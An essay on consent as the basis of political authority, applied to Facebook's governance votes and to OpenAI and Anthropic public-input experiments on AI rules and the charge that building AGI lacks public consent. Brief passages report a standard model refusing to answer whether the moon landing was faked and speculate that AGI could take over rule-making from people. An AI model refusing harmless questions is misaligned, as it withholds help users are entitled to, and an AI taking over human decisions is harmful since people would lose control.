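# Consent of the governed and the legitimacy of AI developers

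## Consent as the source of political authority, from Locke to the internet companies (1689 to 2012)

Political philosophers have long asked what could give anyone the right to make decisions that bind other people, or "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do" (Bagg and Knight, *Legitimacy*, 2014). This right is called political legitimacy, and it is distinct from ruling well. One answer is consent of the governed, the idea that political authority is rightful only if those subject to it have agreed to it. People now ask the same question about AI developers, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, because their decisions affect people who never chose them. Critics say the developers are reshaping society without permission, while some developers have asked samples of the public what rules their models should follow.

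### Locke's argument

The English philosopher John Locke gave the principle its classic form in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke supposes that people without a government are free to act as they think fit, "without asking leave", and equal in that nobody has more authority than anybody else. A moral law forbids them to harm one another, and each of them may punish those who break it. This works badly because they have no settled law that everyone recognises, no impartial judge (people judge their own cases, and favour themselves), and often no force strong enough to carry out a just sentence. They therefore have good reason to want a government, but Locke holds that only their own agreement can give a government a right over them.

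The agreement has two stages, which Locke sets out in sections 95 to 99. Individuals first unite into a community, and each must consent for himself; those who decline stay as free as they were. From then on the majority decides. Locke's main reason is that a single body has to move one way, and it goes where the greater force carries it. He adds that unanimity is next to impossible, because illness and business keep many people away from any assembly, and those who do come disagree. A law therefore binds even the person who voted against it, because he agreed to join a body that decides by majority. The members may also agree to require more than a majority. On this account a majority has no authority over people who never joined.

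Locke argues that the majority gives the legislature its power on trust. He calls it "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", meaning that legislators hold it as a trustee holds someone else's money. If they work against those ends, they forfeit the power, and the people may place it elsewhere. Legislators may not transfer the power to make laws, because the people gave it only to them. The people could not give them unlimited power either, because nobody has unlimited power over his own life to give away. In section 220, Locke adds that telling people they may replace their rulers once the chains are on is "rather Mockery than Relief", so they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it.

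The difficulty is that hardly anyone remembers agreeing to be governed. Locke denies that an ancestor's promise is enough, since a father cannot bind his children by any contract. He argues instead that each person consents separately on coming of age, which is why nobody notices it happening. Some people give express consent, which they state openly, for example by an oath, a signature or a vote. Others give only tacit consent, which observers infer from their conduct. Locke counts owning land in a country as tacit consent, and even lodging there for a week or travelling freely on its roads.

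Locke also gives tacit consent less force than express consent. Tacit consent obliges a person to obey only while he has property in the country or is present there, and someone who sells his property and leaves is free to join another country or help found one. Nor does it make anyone a member, so a foreigner may live quietly under a government all his life and owe obedience to its laws without belonging to it. Express consent does make a person a member, and Locke thinks it binds for life unless the government dissolves or a public act releases him. So even if Locke is right, his account gives little support to arguments that rely on tacit consent, such as the claim that using a chatbot amounts to agreement.

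### Hume's objection and the retreat to hypothetical consent

The Scottish philosopher David Hume disputed Locke's account of consent in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued partly from history, claiming that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Admirers of the English Revolution of 1688 cited it as government by consent, but by Hume's count a majority among seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. Even in democratic Athens, he estimated, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws ever voted on them.

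A determined Lockean can accept all of this and conclude that most governments have lacked the right to rule. The essay's argument about tacit consent is harder to accept. Hume argues that staying in a country implies consent only where a person believes he has a choice. A poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. We may as well say, Hume writes, that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on the ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the ocean and perish to leave it. Hume also imagines a usurper who keeps such good order for a dozen years that nobody dares murmur. If residence is consent, his subjects consent to his rule, though they detest him, as fully as they later consent to that of the prince who drives him out.

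Hume allows one fairly clear example of consent, the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. That person knew the terms and could have lived elsewhere. Most people born under a government have neither useful knowledge of the terms nor a realistic alternative.

Hume thought people ought to obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. He thought promises bind for the same sort of reason, so tracing the duty to obey back to a promise adds nothing. He still called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have where it really exists, but he thought it hardly ever does.

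Later philosophers mostly stopped looking for actual agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Immanuel Kant accepted Hume's historical account and treated the contract as a test, which a law passes if everyone subject to it could have consented to it. In the twentieth century, John Rawls asked for a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. This is hypothetical consent, which people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they have given it.

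Hypothetical consent answers Hume's objection because it does not require anyone to have actually agreed. It is suspect for the same reason, since a patient who would have agreed to an operation if asked has not agreed to it. The test seems to detect whether an arrangement is reasonable, which is worth knowing but is different from whether people consented to it. A follower of Rawls can reply that the real problem is when people may coerce one another, and that the right thing to look for is reasons everybody can share, whether or not anyone has agreed. That reply has some force for constitutions, but less for a single organisation that wants to rely on hypothetical consent, because whoever specifies the conditions of the hypothetical agreement has considerable control over the answer.

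### Valid consent, and the difference between being useful and having a right

Those who still base political authority on actual consent generally require that people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without unbearable consequences. A. John Simmons, a leading modern defender of the Lockean view, holds in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that consent cannot bind people if they gave it under conditions that made it unfree or uninformed. Consent must also have definite terms. On Simmons's reading of Locke, power stays legitimate only while rulers use it within those terms, and an agreement to whatever the other party later decides sets none.

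The remaining condition, for authority that continues over time, is a way to withdraw. Locke did not generally accept this condition, since he thought an express promise of membership lasts for life. He did let tacit consent lapse when a person leaves, and he let the community as a whole take power back from a government that betrays its trust. But the lifelong bond is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. Someone who agreed to one arrangement and cannot leave when it becomes another is in much the same position as Hume's passenger.

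Simmons's larger contribution is to distinguish a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. It is legitimate with respect to a particular person if it has the right to impose duties on that person, to have them obeyed and to enforce them. Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient and generous, treat its willing customers perfectly and make the world better, but none of that gives it a right to have you as a client or to bill you for services you did not ask for. Simmons thinks the same is true of states, so a state can be legitimate with respect to those who consented to it and illegitimate with respect to their neighbours who did not.

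Kant's followers disagree. Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to enter one, and anyone who stays outside wrongs their neighbours. Simmons replies that if the neighbours already have a secure society and the outsider respects their rights, it is hard to see how the outsider injures them. He adds that a duty to join some state does not explain a duty to obey a particular one. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, objects for a different reason, arguing that consent is only one of several grounds for legitimate authority and that distributive justice is another.

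Simmons may well demand too much of states. If only a state can supply courts and police, perhaps a decent one may rule people who never agreed to it. Even so, the distinction between justification and legitimacy still holds, and it applies more strongly to a company, which usually cannot claim that social life would collapse without it. A company that points to the good its product does has addressed its justification but not its legitimacy.

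The word "legitimacy" has a second use that causes similar trouble. The sociologist Max Weber used it to describe people's beliefs, calling a regime legitimate if those under it accept its authority. Social scientists have reasons to study this belief, since it keeps a political order stable. But it fails as an account of the right to rule because, as Simmons points out, a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. People can also turn against a government that does have the right to govern them. Opinion polls about a company measure acceptance. They can be evidence about consent, but their results neither give the company authority nor take it away.

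### Companies and Facebook's experiment with voting

The consent principle is hard to apply to a company, which passes no laws and claims no right to anyone's obedience. Users who dislike its terms can close their accounts, so they seem to have the freedom to refuse that Hume's artisan lacked. Locke also holds that free individuals may act without asking permission, and that any number of them may combine for their own purposes "because it injures not the freedom of the rest". On that view, people who start a firm need nobody's permission, and the consent principle does not apply to them.

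The argument then depends on whether the freedom of the rest really is untouched. If most of a person's friends, customers or employers use one service, leaving it is possible but difficult, and the company's rules on speech and privacy affect that person much as laws do. The company also decides some things for people who never signed up, though it claims no authority over them and they have no account to close. Whether to call this political power is partly a choice of words, but Locke was moved by the same practical worry, that somebody else has decided for people who had no way to decline.

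In *Consent of the Networked* (2012), the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon argued that firms such as Google and Facebook had come to exercise a kind of sovereignty over their users' online lives, and that users should make that power answer to them, as citizens had done with kings. She did not think it was enough for users to click "I agree" under a long contract.

By then Facebook had been trying something similar for three years. In February 2009 it changed its terms. The new terms, according to Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, let the company keep using people's information for advertising indefinitely after they had left. Users protested, and the company backed down. It then announced that users would comment and vote on its governing documents, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "companies like ours need to develop new models of governance"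 (Facebook, 2009). A later change would go to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if more than 30 percent of active users voted, and otherwise advisory.

Greenemeier reported in *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* that some users called Facebook's promise of a vote hollow from the start, because millions of people were unlikely to take part. In the first vote, in April 2009, the threshold for a valid result was about 60 million people, and turnout was 0.32 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three quarters of the voters chose the new documents, and Facebook said it would set the threshold aside and treat the result as valid. In the second vote, in June 2012, 342,632 people took part, or 0.038 percent of users by The Daily Dot's figures. Engelmann and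 colleagues found that 86.9 percent of them rejected the proposed changes, but Facebook applied the threshold and adopted the changes anyway.

The third vote was partly on whether to keep holding votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Elliot Schrage (2012) wrote for Facebook that triggering votes by the number of comments had rewarded quantity over quality. He added that the company now had over a billion users and, being publicly traded, answered to regulators around the world. It therefore proposed to keep the comment periods and end the votes. In December 2012, 668,872 people voted, and 589,141 of them, or 88 percent, wanted to keep the existing documents. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million people had voted. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) reported that fewer than one percent of users had taken part, despite emails and notices in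 their news feeds, and that the company would go ahead with the changes.

Facebook had a reasonable point that about 0.06 percent of users, who had selected themselves, could hardly speak for a billion others, and the comments did lead the company to revise some of its drafts. But low turnout does not mean the absent majority agreed. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 user comments from around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice, including from people who discovered the announcement in a spam folder after voting had closed. Locke expected illness and business to keep people from assemblies, but he let the majority act for the absent only because everyone had first agreed to form one body, and he left its members free to require more than a majority. Facebook's users had formed no such body. The company set the turnout threshold itself, waived it when users voted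 for what the company wanted, and enforced it when they voted against.

Facebook ended up with public input, meaning opinions gathered from the public that a company may use or ignore. The distinction that matters for AI is between this and public authorization, a stronger form in which the affected public, or a body entitled to act for it, makes a decision that permits and limits what the company does. If the threshold had been within reach, the votes might have come close to authorization, at least for users and for the documents on the ballot.

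Users could vote on the rules of the service but never on its products. In the same 2009 announcement, Facebook kept control of all decisions about the products' timing and rollout, so long as they were consistent with the documents users had approved.

The same distinction applies to the argument about AI developers. A public might authorize the rules a model follows, which some developers write down as a constitution, a set of principles they train the model on. Or it might authorize the decision to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Authorizing the rules does not authorize building AGI. The relevant public also differs, since a model's users may be the right people to ask about how it should answer them, while AGI would affect everyone, including people who never use it. A developer can also rewrite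 a constitution next year if people change their minds. It is much less clear how anyone would withdraw consent to AGI once it exists, which makes Locke's remark about being free to act only after the chains are on hard to dismiss.

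## Public input on AI rules at OpenAI and Anthropic (2016 to 2026)

In 2016 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, told *The New Yorker* that the organisation was planning a way to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" By 2023, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he was instead describing a plan in which representatives of governments and trusted international institutions would write down what AI systems should do and must never do. Developers would then work from that document. Either plan would have come close to public authorization, because someone other than the developer would have made the decision. In 2024 the critic Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, asked what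 had happened to the elected board. By then OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had run several smaller exercises, all of them closer to public input than to public authorization.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit organisation offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The call, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish a report. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides on an outcome by a transparent method. OpenAI said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

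This was a reasonable way to run a pilot, and OpenAI said openly that finding better methods mattered more than the specific answers. It steered the teams towards questions about how models behave, such as when an assistant should give medical advice, because it could test different behaviours against each other. It acknowledged that people could also decide democratically about AI's economic effects and who should share its benefits, but the grants did not cover those questions.

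Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and OpenAI published the lessons from the ten winners in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024). Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This makes it harder to treat a survey as consent, since the answer may depend on the day of the survey. OpenAI concluded that a good process should reach the values that change more slowly and be sensitive or frequent enough to catch real changes of view. Participants seem to have had a similar idea, since a clause saying that policies should be updated regularly won 85 percent support on average in one team's sessions.

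Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A developer that relies on online volunteers therefore tends to hear from people who already like its products.

The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues, whose American participants produced guidelines with over 72 percent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans each, even on vaccine information. The team designed its process to find proposals with support across divided groups, so the figure is better evidence that such proposals exist than that people agree in general. In every session, a few people objected to any limits on which questions an assistant could answer, and majority voting overrode them. After the grants, OpenAI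 set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models.

### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic went further and trained a model on what the public asked for. The company uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which one model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written constitution. Those choices then guide the training. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for Claude, the company's main model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. Anthropic had already disclosed the judgment calls behind it in a 2023 post, also titled *Collective Constitutional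 AI*.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because participants in unscreened trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. This screening probably left out many people whom AI will affect but who had not been paying attention to it. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample too much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT.

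Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples of suitable rules, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. It also removed proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, including one to bar people with criminal records from using AI. Participants could help write the rules but, like Facebook's users a decade earlier, had no say over the product.

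Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. To find this score, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

**group-aware consensus = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)**

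The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. The cut-off for the public constitution was 0.723. A statement that 85 percent of each group supported would score 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and just miss it.

Multiplying the groups' shares of agreement gives a small group a good deal of protection. Suppose group A contains 80 percent of the participants and group B contains 20 percent. If 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree with a statement, overall support is (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.6), or 88 percent, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the statement fails. A statement with 86 percent support in each group would score 0.74 and pass, though fewer people support it overall.

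This is stricter than Locke's majority rule, arguably with good reason, because these participants had never agreed to form a single body. But an algorithm had identified the opinion groups from voting patterns, and nobody had chosen to join them. A minority that the algorithm did not identify would have had no special protection.

The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the ranking until they also had 95, at a score of 0.723. They wanted similar lengths so that training would work and the comparison would be fair. These are good engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement consent requires. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, statements with less support would have qualified.

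Chance probably also affected which statements made the cut-off. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received only about 140 on average. With two groups of equal size, a score near the cut-off would then have a standard error of about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70, so quite a few could have fallen on either side of the cut-off.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result, published as Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seed statements, which the researchers had written, were unlikely to have made much difference. But at least two of them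 appear in the public constitution almost word for word, one about being as helpful as possible and one against racist or sexist remarks. Participants voted for both and would quite likely have suggested something similar anyway.

### What changed in the model

The researchers trained two small models with the same data, prompts and settings, changing only the constitution. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

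When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and language understanding (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 percent for the standard one), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (85.6 and 85.2 percent).

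The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. Human raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system also used to rank chess players. The standard model scored 22 and the public model 0, each with a margin of about 9. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, then explain the gap as a difference in helpfulness. Since models earn higher ratings by winning comparisons, raters probably found the standard model slightly less harmful. Under the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant.

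The public constitution seems to have done little harm to performance and may have reduced bias. It is less clear how closely the model followed it, because the researchers couldn't measure that directly. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, one public principle favours conversation "without filter", while another favours the response that least promotes hate speech. Most of the difficult decisions in moderating an online forum involve weighing these two aims against each other, and the participants never had to do that.

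The researchers also kept control of some technical choices that greatly affected the model. Early versions, trained with too much weight on harmlessness, replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous inappropriate responses. The team fixed this by changing the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, which participants had not voted on. Anthropic reported that this balance mattered far more than it had expected. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. A thousand volunteers probably could not have settled such technical questions, but a public that decides only the text of a constitution has less control over the model than it may think.

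### What reached the models people use

The public model was a research experiment. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it hoped developers would bring such processes into their foundation models, the large general models behind their products. Anthropic did so to a limited extent when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the constitution was the same as in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas were already in that constitution, so the single addition understates how far Claude's rules matched what participants wanted. Still, Anthropic chose which of the remaining ideas to adopt.

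OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a constitution is its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

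OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI noted that the model had learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model, and put the proposals through internal review.

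Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), set out what happened to the main proposals:

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Accepted: models may write it about any politician, party or campaign, if it does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics |
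| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it allowed | Deferred: OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards first |

OpenAI was probably right to refuse tailored political content, because participants considered one prompt at a time and the harm comes from millions of such messages reaching people who were never consulted. But if participants knew too little about the wider effects for their disagreement to change the rules, their 80 percent agreement is not strong support for the rules either. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not checked with participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

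Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In January 2026 it replaced Claude's list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. The document lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and would probably consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology on future versions of the document, but it did not mention consulting a sample of the public.

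The change in format may be part of the explanation. Anthropic now thinks a model will use better judgment if it understands why it should behave in a certain way, and short statements that people vote on separately are hard to combine into a connected argument. Willison estimates in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), which is a lot to ask a random sample of adults to read. A public panel could still have reviewed a draft or settled some of the disputed questions.

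### Whether this is market research

A sceptic could call all of this market research, in which a company asks a sample of people which version of its product they prefer, uses the answers it likes and calls the process democratic. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* raised a similar suspicion in its title. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed OpenAI's grants and interviewed members of several teams. They praised the teams' ingenuity but noted that OpenAI works under a profit motive, which may rule out more far-reaching kinds of participation. They also observed that public participation is much easier for a company when it concerns only one product.

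Moats and Ganguly found that nearly all the projects were variations on Polis, probably because OpenAI's call had asked for methods that work online with large numbers of people and had outlined a similar system. One exception was Ubuntu-AI, which developed a system to credit and pay African artists whose work helps to train image models. It dealt with who owns the data and who profits from it, questions that a vote on how chatbots should behave cannot settle. Moats and Ganguly concluded that participation in AI should perhaps not happen through AI companies alone.

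The comparison with market research is partly unfair. Companies do not usually publish their survey data, list their own doubtful decisions or give extra weight to a minority that dislikes the product, but OpenAI and Anthropic did at least some of this. Huang and colleagues were also careful not to claim that their participants spoke for the American public. Binding a company to the results of a first experiment with a thousand people would have been unwise, particularly when opinions could change within days.

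The sceptic is right about authority, though. OpenAI's grant teams recruited their own participants and could write their own questions, but in every case the developer could ignore the answers. Good methods make the input more informative without limiting what the developer may do with it. Neither company promised in advance to adopt whatever passed an agreed threshold, within legal and safety limits, although either could have.

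OpenAI said from the start, in its 2023 call, that public input efforts were "complements rather than substitutes for regulation" and that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. That is a fair defence against the charge of pretending to be a democracy. It also means that the authority to limit developers has to come from somewhere else, and public input cannot fill the gap if governments do not act. Huang and colleagues similarly warned that their method, which did not deal with how AI companies are run or governed, could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

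## The charge that building AGI lacks public consent (2024 to 2026)

The OpenAI and Anthropic projects asked people how a model should behave and left the companies to decide whether to build more powerful ones. Several critics think the decision to build needs permission too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody may impose a grave or irreversible change on other people without their authorization.
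2. Building AGI would impose such a change on nearly everyone.
3. The people it would affect have not authorized it, and neither has any body entitled to act for them.
4. So AI developers may not build AGI on their own decision alone.

Giving the model better values does not answer this argument, since approving a model's rules does not authorize anyone to build AGI. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) explain the difference in terms of who controls the agenda. A company that accepts public input has already decided which questions the public can weigh in on, and Lazar and Pascal expect the billions invested in the company to determine the answers to the others, such as where the training data comes from. They want democracies to decide whether to build AGI at all, as well as what guardrails to put around it.

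### From Clark's question to a charge of tyranny

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised an early version of the question in *Import AI 337* (2023), an issue of his newsletter. He asked how much permission AI developers need from society "before irrevocably changing society". He observed that social networks and ride-hailing companies had grown with little regard for the societies they were changing, and wondered whether AI should do the same. He left the question unanswered, listing it among the things that confused him, and said that his own influence made him uneasy.

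In a 2024 essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued that developers need the public's permission to build AGI, citing the Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. She also replied to several of the objections discussed below.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition is vague, because buy-in could mean a binding decision or a favourable mood, and the statement named no one to judge whether it had been met. The institute's director, Aguirre, had made a longer case for stopping short of AGI that March in *Keep the Future Human*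 (2025).

Criticism became sharper in 2026. Vox's *Who gave AI companies the right to build the future?* opens with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project that built the atomic bomb, testifying at a government hearing in 1954. The comparison poses problems for both sides, because elected leaders ordered the bomb but not AGI, and they kept the bomb secret from voters. That September the philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, called it tyranny for companies to build superintelligence without people's consent. In November the journalist Garrison Lovely put the argument directly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

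### Whether building AGI changes everyone's life

Someone who thinks AGI is decades away, or mostly marketing, can reject the second premise, but AI developers cannot easily do so because they made the predictions themselves. Amodei has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans", a phrase Lovely (2026) quotes against him in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Torres writes that Amodei sees a 25 percent chance of the technology killing everyone. This overstates Amodei's claim. He said in 2025 that things could go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. But even a much smaller chance of extinction would be grave.

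The change might also be hard to undo. Lazar and Pascal expect that an AGI better than people at most tasks would also be better at making and enforcing rules. People would be tempted to let it run clubs and workplaces, then government agencies, and eventually to let it set society's priorities. An essay from OpenAI points out that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can do that work, people lose one of their oldest ways of withdrawing consent from a government.

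A developer could reply that an AGI locked in a laboratory changes nobody's life, so permission should be required to release it but not to build it. Societies treat many products this way, but it seems less safe for AGI, because a company that has spent billions on a model has strong reasons to release it, rivals will hurry to catch up, and somebody may steal the model. The public would have fewer options by the time it was asked. Still, the distinction between building and release has some use, since a public could authorize research up to a certain point and reserve the later decisions.

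### Whether using AI counts as consent

More than a billion people use AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and most of them tried it voluntarily. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) takes the growth in use as a sign that very many people would be disappointed if the companies disappeared. That seems right. Defenders of the companies sometimes go further and argue that using AI amounts to consenting to what its developers are doing.

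The difficulty is what exactly the user has agreed to. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, notes that consent has a subject, a scope and a duration, so lending someone your car for an errand does not authorize every journey. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan meals has agreed to a service on certain terms. The conditions of valid consent give the following results:

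| Condition | A chatbot user | Someone who never uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the agreement covers | Roughly, for the service; hardly at all for the AGI project | Has received no terms |
| Can refuse without unbearable cost | Often, though less so if an employer requires AI | Can refuse the product but not its effects on society |
| Agrees to definite terms | Yes for today's product, but not for whatever the company builds next | Has agreed to nothing |
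| Can withdraw | Can close the account, which does not stop AGI | Has nothing to withdraw from |

So a user may well consent to the chatbot, but that consent does not extend to AGI. Samuel made the same point by distinguishing AI built for a particular task, which many people want, from a machine meant to surpass people in general.

Non-users are in a worse position, and they already bear some of the costs. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in 2026 that AI companies' demand for memory chips had helped push up the average price of computer software and accessories by 15 percent. People who buy a laptop pay more whether or not they ever use a chatbot. Consumers also did not decide how fast the industry would grow. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) attributes the boom to investors, pointing to about $1 trillion of capital spending by the big technology companies. The article's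 title goes too far, since investors spend partly because they expect customers, but buying a subscription does not amount to consenting to investment on that scale.

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare what five philosophers accept as consent. They focus mainly on governments that use AI, but the comparison is also useful for judging AI developers. Thomas Hobbes counted continued obedience as acceptance even when people obey out of need, which Chung and Schiff think makes consent indistinguishable from submission. John Locke's tacit consent requires a realistic way to leave, which Chung and Schiff think people lose when they depend on digital platforms. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted citizens to take part in making the laws and did not accept silence as agreement. The number of actual users hardly matters to John Rawls's test of hypothetical consent.

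Of the five, the libertarian Robert Nozick gives the most support to a company with willing customers, because he required only that exchanges be voluntary and violate nobody's rights. But even on his view, the billion users cannot consent for everyone else, so their voluntary exchanges with the company don't settle whether it may endanger other people.

### Why a hostile poll is not a refusal

Critics can also point to survey data. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Torres cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Torres also cites Glassdoor figures in which the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI fell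 from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent.

People can use AI heavily and still give these answers, just as people who drive to work every day can want lower speed limits. But the polls do not show that Torres is right to infer that voters would probably end the effort to build AGI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want AGI in twenty years, or next year with better safeguards. The polls also covered only Americans, though AGI would affect people everywhere.

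Poll respondents answer a question somebody else wrote, usually without hearing the arguments, and their answers bind nobody, so a poll is not a decision. If 64 percent had said AI was moving too slowly, that would not have authorized a developer to build AGI. Critics who accept this must also accept that the actual result does not forbid building it.

The polls can still help test a developer's claim that the public has silently agreed. That claim needs some evidence of agreement, and these results point the other way. Chung and Schiff suggest tracking, partly through surveys, whether communities believe that AI governance is fair, but such surveys would still measure acceptance.

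### Ignorance, inevitability and precedent

Some defenders of the industry doubt that the public knows enough to decide. They cite a remark, attributed to Henry Ford on thin evidence, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. Samuel replies that voters can, without settling technical details, say whether they want safety rules before a disaster or penalties after one, and whether some kinds of AI should exist at all.

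This argument is convincing about aims but less so about risks. Whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is worth taking is a question of values, but whether the chance is 1 percent or 30 percent is a factual question on which experts disagree. The public would therefore need good briefing before deciding, which is part of the case for citizens' assemblies. Developers who argue that people understand AI too poorly to refuse it also cannot count people's use of it as informed consent.

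Another common objection is that nobody can stop technological progress. Lazar and Pascal respond that societies have held back human cloning. Samuel adds that biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and that a 1967 treaty restricts weapons in space. These examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it would be easy with AI. None is a close match, because nobody expected to earn trillions from human cloning, and AI is far more useful to companies and armies.

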